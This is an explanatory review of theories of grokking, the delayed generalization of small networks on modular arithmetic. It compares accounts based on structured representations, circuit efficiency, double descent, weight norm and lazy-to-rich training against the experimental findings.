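# Why neural networks grok: theoretical explanations of the delayed generalization reported by Alethea Power and colleagues

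## What Power and colleagues observed, and what a theory must explain

Grokking is a long delay between when a neural network fits its training data and when it answers new examples correctly. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match a set of known answers. Usually a network improves on new examples as it improves on the training examples, and engineers stop training when it no longer improves on the new ones. In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Grokking* that small networks could answer every training question correctly, fail on almost all unseen questions for a very long time, and then, with no change to the data or training procedure, come to answer the unseen questions perfectly too.

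Power and colleagues discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and automatic tests later detected the unexpected accuracy. The science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein coined "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it. The experiments don't establish that kind of understanding, so here grokking means only generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Memorization means fitting the training examples without a rule that works on unseen ones.

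### One table of 9,312 equations

The best-known example is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. Dividing 3 by 5 means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. That number is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, and 100 wraps round to 3. The first number in a division can take 97 values and the second only 96, since one cannot divide by zero, so the complete table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations.

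Power and colleagues picked half of these equations at random as training data. The other half was validation data, used only to check the result and not to adjust the parameters. Validation accuracy, which many papers call test accuracy, is the share of these held-out equations that the network answers correctly. Random guessing would score about 1%.

Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 20 comes after 19, or even that the symbols stand for numbers, so the task resembles filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Some tasks that look different to a person are therefore equivalent for the network. Leaving out zero and relabeling the symbols turns multiplication modulo 97 into addition modulo 96, and division into subtraction. Division and subtraction did need about the same amount of data.

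The network was a tiny transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, with 2 layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. For each question, it computed a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer, then used a standard formula called softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice for tasks of this kind is the cross-entropy loss, which Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, define formally; with one right answer per question it comes down to

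loss = −log(probability given to the correct answer),

averaged over the examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6. One that gives the correct answer 99% has a loss of about 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step: it works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that helps. Power and colleagues usually computed each step from a batch of 512 equations, so one pass through the 4,656 training equations took about nine steps.

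They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out noise, and divides it by a running estimate of their typical size. Its steps therefore stay about the same size even if all the gradients shrink a thousandfold. This matters late in training, when the network has fit the training set and the gradients have become very small.

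Two more terms appear in almost every theory of grokking. The weight norm is the size of a network's parameters, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks the parameters toward zero. In most of Power and colleagues' experiments, it shrank every parameter by about 0.1% per step, so a parameter could stay large only if the loss kept pushing it away from zero.

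### The million-step run

In the division experiment, training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, or roughly a hundred passes through the data. Validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues write that the improvement started at 1,000 times the steps needed to fit the training data, but the figures they give for the run imply that it started at about 100 times and finished at about 1,000 times.

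The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and then fell. The loss could rise while accuracy stayed flat because accuracy depends only on whether answers are correct, while the loss also depends on how confident the network is in them. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 97 has a loss of about 4.6 on that question. If it becomes more confident in its wrong answer and the probability of the correct one falls to 1 in a million, the loss triples to about 13.8, but the accuracy doesn't change.

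A loss that falls, rises and falls again is called double descent, and it was already familiar in 2022. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, had shown that the test error of image classifiers can follow this curve as the model gets larger, and also as the same model trains for longer. The peak sits near the point where the model can only just fit its training data. It was most pronounced when some training labels were wrong, though it also appeared in some settings with clean labels.

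Power and colleagues suspected that they had found something different from double descent. In their experiments, the second descent in validation loss came long after the training loss had become very small, sometimes tens of thousands of passes through the data later, and validation accuracy never fell along the way. These differences in timing and shape are fair grounds for suspicion, but the two curves could still have a common cause, and later theorists have argued that they do.

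### What lengthens the wait

The regularities across many runs constrain a theory more than the single run does. The most important is that, over a range of training set sizes, networks trained on less data still reached 100% validation accuracy but took longer to do so. In most machine learning, a smaller training set lowers the final accuracy.

Power and colleagues measured how the time to generalize depends on the amount of training data, using the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Performing one rearrangement after another gives a third, so the table of all pairs has 14,400 entries. With 25–30% of the table as training data, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. These increases compound, so if 1% means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% down to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit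 the training data hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, falling as the training set shrank. In every task on which the networks generalized at all, the time to generalize grew roughly exponentially as training data was removed.

With larger training sets, the delay shrinks and the training and validation curves rise nearly together. Grokking is therefore most pronounced when the training set is close to the smallest size from which the network can generalize within the available training steps.

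Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found that more training data can slow generalization. They trained small transformers on three-digit multiplication and on a table-filling task from DNA sequence alignment. In multiplication, extra data made the networks generalize sooner, then made little further difference. In the alignment task, the networks generalized fastest at an intermediate dataset size. Beyond that size, both the training and validation curves took longer to rise, though the gap between them still narrowed. The original finding about the delay therefore still holds, but a theory should not predict that the total time to generalize always falls as data is added.

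### Operations that never generalized

On some tables, the networks did not generalize within the step limit. When Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, the networks fitted the training examples but did not generalize, even with 95% of the table as training data.

Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, give reason to doubt that the networks are too small to represent the rule. They worked out by hand the weights of a network that computes polynomials of this difficult kind with 100% accuracy. Ordinary training does not find such solutions. However, their network joins several specialized parts, so it does not prove that the simpler networks they trained could have represented the same solution.

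Their training experiments suggest which tasks networks can generalize on. Networks generalized when the answer could be computed by transforming each number separately, adding the results and transforming the sum. On (4x + y²)³ modulo 97, which has this form, test accuracy reached 100%. Adding the term xy lowered it to 2.27%, with training accuracy still at 100%. The boundary is not sharp, since one polynomial without this form reached 72% modulo 97, though under 3% modulo 23. Even so, a theory of grokking has to allow for cases in which a network memorizes the training data without later generalizing.

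### Weight decay, and the run without it

Power and colleagues also compared ways of training on S5, with a limit of 100,000 steps. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights toward zero, more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize compared with most of the other interventions, which included different learning rates, added noise, and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead also worked, though not quite as well. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise helped somewhat. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had to be within a range of about a factor of ten for the network to generalize.

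Later work has confirmed how much weight decay matters. In a replication on arithmetic modulo 97, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies it as the dominant factor and reports good results only in a narrow range of weight decay strengths.

Weight decay helped generalization more than any other intervention in the original experiments, but grokking also occurred without it. The famous million-step run used Adam with no weight decay. Power and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose this setup to emphasize how late generalization can begin. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe weight decay as having "proved essential" in those experiments.

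*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also reports a two-layer network that generalized on modular addition without weight decay. However, the network trained on 80% of the table, and with that much data there would probably be little delay, so the experiment is more relevant to generalization than to grokking.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study the delay itself in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input contains one weak feature that always indicates the correct label and hundreds of random, uninformative features. The model quickly fits most of the training labels through accidental patterns in the random features. Its reliance on the informative feature grows far more slowly, over a time inversely proportional to that feature's strength, and test accuracy rises only as this reliance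 grows. They prove that this delay can occur without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can keep the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. A transformer learning division has no ready-made informative feature in its input, so the proof does not establish what happened in the million-step run.

### The questions left open

Several rival explanations followed the 2022 paper. Bertolotti and Cazzola surveyed 45 articles on grokking, found inconsistent results, and concluded that more than one mechanism may cause it. The observations above are fairly hard for a theory to explain together.

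A theory must explain why the network reaches the memorized solution so much sooner than the rule. Neither a lack of capacity nor difficulty in memorizing is the reason. When Power and colleagues gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers, every network still reached 100% training accuracy, and in about the usual time.

A network's parameters keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%, partly because the loss is still above zero. For example, a network that gives each correct answer a probability of 99.9% has a loss of about 0.001, which gradient descent can reduce further. But this loss comes only from equations that the network already answers correctly, and it is not obvious why reducing it should produce a rule that works for equations outside the training set.

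Power and colleagues guessed that noise in the training steps drives the network toward "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. In a preliminary test on S5, networks in flatter regions had higher validation accuracy (a rank correlation of about −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy). Flatness could equally be a cause or a result of generalization.

Networks trained on less data take longer to generalize. A theory must explain why this time grows exponentially as the training set shrinks, while the time needed to memorize the training set stays nearly constant.

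A theory must explain why weight decay helps so much. Decay toward the random starting point works almost as well as decay toward zero, even though it does not favour small weights in the same way. The simplest explanation, that small weights suit these tasks, does not account for this.

**How can grokking happen without weight decay?** A theory that attributes grokking to shrinking weights needs another explanation for what caused it in the million-step run, which used no weight decay.

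## Structured representations, efficient circuits and the link to double descent

A network represents each input as a vector, or list of numbers. These vectors start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Ziming Liu, Kitouni and colleagues argued that a network generalizes when its vectors settle into a pattern that matches the task. On this theory, the minimum amount of training data a network needs to generalize is the amount that determines this pattern.

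### How a network can answer a sum it has never seen

Ziming Liu and colleagues studied a network simple enough to analyze. It learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 and represents each number k as a vector Eₖ. To answer 6 + 8, the network adds E₆ and E₈ and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer.

Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and the decoder correctly outputs 14. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9, so it outputs 14 again, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training data. Four vectors related in this way form the corners of a parallelogram.

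Training can force parallelograms to form. Suppose the training data contain both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, the training loss is zero, and the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. Then E₀ + E₂ must equal E₁ + E₁. Similarly, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 force E₁ + E₃ = E₂ + E₂. Adding the two equations and canceling gives E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, so a network that has learned 1 + 2 will also answer 0 + 3 correctly. Enough equations of this kind force the ten vectors to be evenly spaced along a line, and the network then gets every sum right.

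If there are too few equations, the vectors can satisfy them all without forming a line. Ziming Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set allows only a line. It rises steeply when the set contains about 40% of the data, or 22 of the 55 different sums (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one). The networks they trained also had a threshold at about 40%.

To predict how long the line takes to form, they replaced the real training loss with a simpler "effective loss" that depends only on the vectors:

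effective loss = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / (sum of |Eₖ|²)

The average runs over all pairs of training sums, i + j and m + n, that have the same answer. The loss is zero when the vectors form every parallelogram that the training data require. Because the loss is divided by the total size of the vectors, shrinking them all toward zero does not lower it.

Under gradient descent on this loss, the vectors' deviation from the ideal pattern splits into separate components, each decaying exponentially at its own rate. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no parallelogram. The next smallest rate, λ₃, belongs to the slowest component that must disappear, so the time to generalize should scale as 1/λ₃. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero and the line never forms. Above it, λ₃ grows on average as data is added, so generalization takes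 less time. Trained networks followed this trend, though the predicted number of steps was not exact.

This matches the direction of what Power and colleagues found, but Ziming Liu and colleagues did not derive the roughly exponential growth in the wait. More basically, their derivation assumes zero training loss from the start, so it gives how long the structure takes to form but doesn't explain why memorization comes so much earlier.

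They relied on experiments for that gap, training networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and recording when training and validation accuracy each reached 90%. Some networks generalized promptly, some grokked, some only memorized, and some did not fit the training data. The settings that produced grokking lay between those for prompt generalization and those for pure memorization. Networks tended to memorize when the decoder learned quickly and the vectors changed slowly. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, strong dropout in the decoder eliminated the delay. They concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen training settings. The results support that conclusion for these small tasks and show which settings produce the delay, but they do not predict its length.

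### The circuit for addition modulo 113

In modular addition the numbers wrap round, and the vectors form a circle instead of a line. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer uses such circles. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, then analysed the trained network.

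The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles using standard trigonometric identities. The logit for a candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few values of k, called frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. With a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high, but waves of several frequencies all peak together only at the right one. This network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any of them from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except them lowered it by 70%. That is strong evidence that the network really computes its answers this way.

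Nanda and colleagues then measured how well the network did throughout training with only these frequencies and with them removed. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized. From then until about epoch 9,400, the five frequencies grew stronger while the loss on unseen examples hardly changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weight norm dropped sharply, the memorized component faded, and test accuracy jumped. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. However, these measurements cannot forecast grokking, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

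In this set-up the networks grokked only with weight decay or some other penalty. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* likewise describes weight decay as a threshold for these frequencies to form in two-layer networks. But *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that networks that grokked without weight decay showed a similar concentration on a few frequencies, though it calls the comparison "very superficial".

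### Why a network would abandon what it has memorized

Nanda and colleagues showed that a memorizing network gradually builds a second way of answering. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered a reason why the second one wins. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. Their explanation has three premises:

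1. The network can fit the training data with a memorizing circuit or with a generalizing circuit.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

Even after the network gets every training answer right, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss. But they require larger parameters, which weight decay keeps shrinking. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and letting the less efficient one shrink, and test accuracy rises as this happens.

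Varma and colleagues checked this logic in a simulation that used two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. The test loss fell late when all three premises held. It fell along with the training loss when the tables were equally quick to learn, and it never fell when the generalizing table was the less efficient one.

The premise about efficiency implies a minimum dataset size. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new training example separately, so each addition raises the norm it needs to produce a given logit. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for the new example and needs no extra norm. With only a handful of examples, the memorizing circuit should need less norm than the generalizing one, but the norm it needs rises as examples are added. Varma and colleagues call the point at which the two circuits need equal norm the critical dataset size.

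The term has a different meaning in the effective theory, where Ziming Liu and colleagues use it for the dataset size below which the data contain too little information to determine the structure. Varma and colleagues use it for the size below which memorizing is more efficient, even though the network may be able to find the rule.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113. To measure the parameter norm needed for memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. To measure the norm needed for the rule, they used networks that were trained on large datasets and produced their logits almost entirely through the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, but the generalizing networks did not. The results varied a good deal between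 random starting points, but both trends matched the prediction.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a dataset below the critical size, because memorizing would again be more efficient. They called this ungrokking. To test the prediction, they trained networks on the whole table and then continued with only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero. Networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but here the only change was the removal of examples.

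The theory also implies that the threshold should not depend on the strength of weight decay, since it does not change which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Varma and colleagues found the same pattern on several other tasks.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. It would then improve late, but only to middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, about 12–16% of the table, and at least 6 clearly semi-grokked. One of the networks they show reached 83% accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the 6 would have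 done the same with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

Varma and colleagues object that the effective theory does not explain semi-grokking. The objection is fair with regard to the delay, but partial accuracy alone can't distinguish the theories, because vectors that form only some of the parallelograms would also give some correct answers. Ungrokking is a better test. Once the vectors lie on a line, they form every parallelogram, including those that a smaller training set requires. The effective loss is then already zero and does not move the vectors. Under the effective theory, removing data should therefore leave the structure intact, whereas circuit efficiency gives a reason for it to break down.

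### What circuit efficiency leaves out

Varma and colleagues name their theory's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since networks can grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may favor the generalizing circuit in a similar way, but they did not test this. The theory gives a reason for the switch to the generalizing circuit, but it does not explain why that circuit is slower to learn, which it assumes in order to account for the delay. It also does not explain why the time to grok grows so steeply as data is removed.

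Later work has mostly built on the circuit efficiency theory. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) starts from the critical dataset size, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that grokking occurs in a simple regression model, points out that circuit efficiency and other earlier accounts lacked a rigorous end-to-end proof.

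*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates from 210 runs that transformers learning modular addition grok only when weight decay exceeds about 0.016, and it finds that too much decay also prevents grokking. Neither result necessarily contradicts Varma and colleagues' claim that the strength of weight decay does not matter. Their claim is about where a network ends up after training has settled, while the lower limit applies to a fixed training time, so a network with weaker decay might need longer. Failure under very strong decay is outside their theory, which compares two working circuits and does not cover cases where neither survives.

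*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives a reason for caution about rare outcomes. It reports training a transformer with about 12,000 parameters from several random starting points. Three apparent discoveries from single runs, including a hard limit on what the network could learn, were accidents of the starting point. The finding that grokking requires a minimum amount of training data did hold up, and that amount depended more on the number of possible answers than on how the task combined its inputs.

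### Is grokking a form of double descent?

Varma and colleagues regard *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) as the closest earlier work to their own. Davies and colleagues also held that a favored but slowly learned solution overtakes a quickly learned one, and proposed that double descent happens for the same reason.

Their model treats a network as a collection of patterns, each of which can fit some of the training examples. The share that a pattern fits rises along an S-shaped curve with its own speed, starting time and ceiling. The network first learns a simple heuristic that works on new examples, then memorizes, which doesn't help with new examples. Last, it learns a slow pattern that works well on new examples and that training ultimately favors. Double descent occurs if the heuristic is useful: test accuracy rises, falls as memorization takes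 over, and rises again. Grokking occurs if the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect. Changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and the slow pattern is enough to turn double descent into grokking.

Davies and colleagues put the speeds and the final preference into the model by hand, so it shows that one description can fit both curves but doesn't show that one process produces them. Their experiments on division modulo 97 provide some independent support. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifts test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the other questions then falls below chance as the network memorizes. Power and colleagues had distinguished grokking from double descent partly because accuracy never seemed to fall, but this small dip is visible on a logarithmic scale.

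Double descent also occurs as models get larger, so Davies and colleagues looked for the equivalent in grokking. They trained transformers of different widths on the same task for up to 400,000 steps. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose around the size at which the network could fit the training data, and fell again. Some networks were large enough to memorize but did not generalize, while larger ones did both.

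*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used circuit efficiency to predict when double descent occurs. In its experiments on addition modulo 113, larger networks could memorize more examples and needed fewer to generalize. With a small training set, networks of intermediate size should therefore be able to memorize every example but have too little data to generalize. With 2,600 training examples, validation accuracy rose with width, dropped to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and then recovered. The dip was slight with 3,000 examples and disappeared with 4,000 or 5,000. A harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113, produced a pronounced dip with 3,000 examples, as the paper had predicted.

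Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking and show one such run. But most of their evidence is averages over 11 runs, and an intermediate average can also result when some runs generalize and others do not.

### Testing the link

If grokking depends on memorization being faster than generalization, it should disappear in networks that learn the rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this by training small transformers on half of the modular division table and recording how long they took to generalize. They also trained networks of the same sizes on an equal amount of random data to measure how long pure memorization takes.

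Small networks learned the rule sooner than they could have memorized the table, and their generalization was not consistently delayed. This was true even of some networks with ample capacity to memorize. Larger networks could do both faster, but memorization sped up more. Consistent grokking, meaning a delay in all ten runs at a given size, began near the size at which memorization became faster than learning the rule. Across ten prime moduli, the sizes predicted from this crossover and the observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

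Song and Ye then fitted formulas to both times. Extrapolating from these formulas implied that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye still found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

These results support what Davies and colleagues proposed about speed. They also show that Varma and colleagues' third premise depends on network size, since the generalizing solution is not the slow one in small networks. They count against using memorization capacity alone to mark where grokking begins, as Huang and colleagues' diagram does. But Song and Ye did not study double descent, and their formulas describe the two speeds without explaining them.

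Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model, with one weak informative feature and many random ones, addresses the link more directly. Their model reaches the interpolation threshold, the point of barely fitting the training data near which double descent peaks, when the number of random features, d, approaches the number of examples, n. Let ε be the strength of the informative feature and ρ = (n − d)/n the remaining distance from the threshold. Learning the feature takes a time proportional to

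ℓ = 1/(2ερ).

Far from the threshold, this slow learning alone causes the delay. Near the threshold, where ρ is close to zero, a second delay of about ½ ℓ log(1/ρ) adds to the first. The random features fit the part of the labels that the informative feature does not yet account for, and near the threshold this requires very large weights. Test accuracy therefore stays low even after the model has largely learned the informative feature.

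Grokking and double descent therefore overlap in this model but are not the same. The delay before generalization is longer near the threshold, but Gning and Dohmatob prove that grokking also occurs away from it.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a difference between grokking and double descent inside trained networks. They examined the final layer, which reads off the answer, separately from the earlier layers, which build the representation. On modular addition and two other standard grokking tasks, the representation improved steadily from early in training, while the final layer adapted faster and fitted mainly the training examples. In an example of double descent over training time, the representation got worse and the final layer became misaligned with it. They attribute this to an unusual training procedure.

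Davies and colleagues' proposal therefore holds up as a resemblance between grokking and double descent, since parts of the solution develop at different speeds in both, but the evidence does not support a single shared mechanism. In the standard grokking tasks, a good representation formed slowly, whereas in Chou and colleagues' example of double descent, the representation deteriorated. The comparison is also hard to settle while double descent lacks an agreed explanation, as *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) notes for deep networks.

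## Weight norm and late feature learning

The circuit efficiency theory assumes that memorization comes before generalization. *Omnigrok* (Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes that order to the size of the weights at the start of training. In its account, a network that starts with large weights finds a nearby memorizing solution and generalizes only after its weight norm has shrunk.

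### Loss against weight norm

Ziming Liu and colleagues measured how training and test loss depend on the weight norm alone. For each norm, they trained a network while rescaling its weights back to that norm after every step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then flat near zero for all larger norms. The test loss is U-shaped and lowest in a band around some norm w_c, which researchers call the Goldilocks zone.

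Suppose a network starts at a norm w₀ above w_c. It quickly reaches zero training loss, where the gradient almost vanishes, and from then on only weight decay moves the weights. Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm in proportion to its size:

w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt)

The network generalizes when the norm reaches w_c. Setting w(t) = w_c and taking logarithms gives the delay:

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

If the weight norm starts at twice w_c, the logarithm is 0.69, so the delay is 0.69 with a weight decay of 1 and 23.1 with a weight decay of 0.03. These delays are in units of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 they are about 2,300 and 77,000 steps. The starting norm matters less than the weight decay because it enters the formula only through its logarithm. With no weight decay, the formula predicts that the network never generalizes.

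### Inducing and removing the delay

The first test used a "teacher" network with fixed random weights to supply the answers to 100 training examples for a "student" network of the same design. Students that started with weights half the usual size generalized quickly, with or without weight decay. Those that started with weights double the usual size failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. The time they took to fit the training data didn't depend on the decay, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

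Networks do not normally grok on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ziming Liu and colleagues induced grokking by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. On MNIST, the inverse relation held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1, but networks with weaker decay generalized sooner than predicted. For a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude.

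The effect was weaker on other datasets. On 1,000 film reviews from IMDb, a network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted the training data within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. The comparison run had ordinary initial weights but also no weight decay, so it does not isolate the effect of the starting norm. On QM9, a database of small molecules, a network with initial weights three times the usual size was trained on 200 examples, and its test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. That run had no weight decay, so the formula does not account for the late drop. Ziming Liu and colleagues infer some implicit regularization, meaning that the training procedure itself favors certain solutions.

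Their most direct evidence comes from modular addition, the kind of task on which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. When they trained a transformer on this task and held its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

### Why arithmetic groks from ordinary weights

The formula requires the initial weight norm to be above w_c, but standard initialization usually sets it at or below w_c. This explains why networks don't normally grok on MNIST, but not why they grok on modular arithmetic.

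*Omnigrok* therefore also claims that w_c is larger for a bad representation than for a good one. If the vectors for the p numbers are random, the rest of the network has to learn roughly p² separate sums, but if they follow the structure of addition, it has to distinguish only about p cases, for which smaller weights suffice. A starting norm that suits random vectors is then too large for well-organized ones. In the transformer, the norm rose during memorization and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. On MNIST, the raw pixels are already a good enough representation, so this mismatch does not arise.

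With this addition, the theory depends on structure forming slowly, much as the effective theory does. The shrinking norm pushes the network to form that structure, but does not by itself explain why networks grok on some tasks and not others.

### Three claims about the norm

Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

1. A large weight norm can delay generalization.
2. The norm must fall for a network to grok.
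3. A falling norm is enough to make a network generalize.

*Omnigrok* gives good evidence that a large weight norm can delay generalization, because changing the norm changed the delay. It doesn't establish that a falling norm is necessary or sufficient. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

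Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give a counterexample to the idea that grokking requires a falling weight norm. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the addition table, plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. The norm also rose in a second task, learning a quadratic function.

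Kumar and colleagues also present these results as a counterexample to Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency. That goes too far, since the theory is about cross-entropy loss with weight decay, and these experiments used neither.

### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that a linear formula approximates the network's output for an input x:

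f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features of the input, and training only sets the weight of each one. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In rich training, the features also change. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training data using its random initial features and only later learns features that suit the task.

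Large initial weights make training lazy. So does multiplying the network's output by a large number, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues used this to test whether the delay depends on the norm or the laziness. They repeated the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok* with the same initial norm and reduced only the output scale. The delay shrank steadily and then disappeared. In the modular addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

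*Position* (2025) expresses the same idea as the ratio of the size of the initial weights to the size of the target outputs. Shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the targets lowers the ratio and removes the delay.

In the quadratic task, the delay also depends on the number of training examples. The inputs have D dimensions, but the answer depends on only one direction. A network that keeps its initial features needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the function, while one that learns new features needs far fewer. Between these two amounts, a lazy network can fit the training data but fail on new inputs until its features change. In the experiments, networks failed to generalize with 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalized promptly with 500. The delay was also longer when the initial features were poorly suited to the target. Kumar and colleagues do not derive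 how long the delay lasts.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, observed late feature learning directly. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a fixed window from update 4,500 to 12,000. Training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals they fitted a new final layer to the network's current features, using only the training data. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so the features were good enough well before the network's own final layer used them. However, the networks started with a large first layer and used weight decay, so the experiment doesn't separate feature learning from a falling weight norm.

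The lazy-to-rich account has limits. When Kumar and colleagues trained Nanda and colleagues' transformer with weight decay and a variant of Adam, it departed from the lazy approximation early and still grokked. They therefore call the transition from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. Power and colleagues also found that decay toward the starting weights works almost as well as decay toward zero. This fits the account poorly, since pulling weights toward their starting values should keep training lazy.

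### Is a smaller norm enough?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks with equal starting norms. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The pruned network, which they call a grokked ticket, generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data. An unpruned network rescaled to the same starting norm took much longer. Networks pruned to the same degree by other methods were no faster, so neither the starting norm nor sparsity alone explained the grokked ticket's speed.

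The starting norm therefore does not determine the delay. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the norm must fall, because it fell in all these networks as test accuracy rose. The ticket also had an advantage, since Minegishi and colleagues chose its connections using a network that had already learned the rule.

In another test, they started from a network that had memorized the training data and removed connections without adjusting the remaining weights. Average test accuracy reached 92%. This supports their view that finding the right subnetwork matters more than shrinking every weight. But removing weights also lowers the norm, so the result doesn't rule out a role for the norm.

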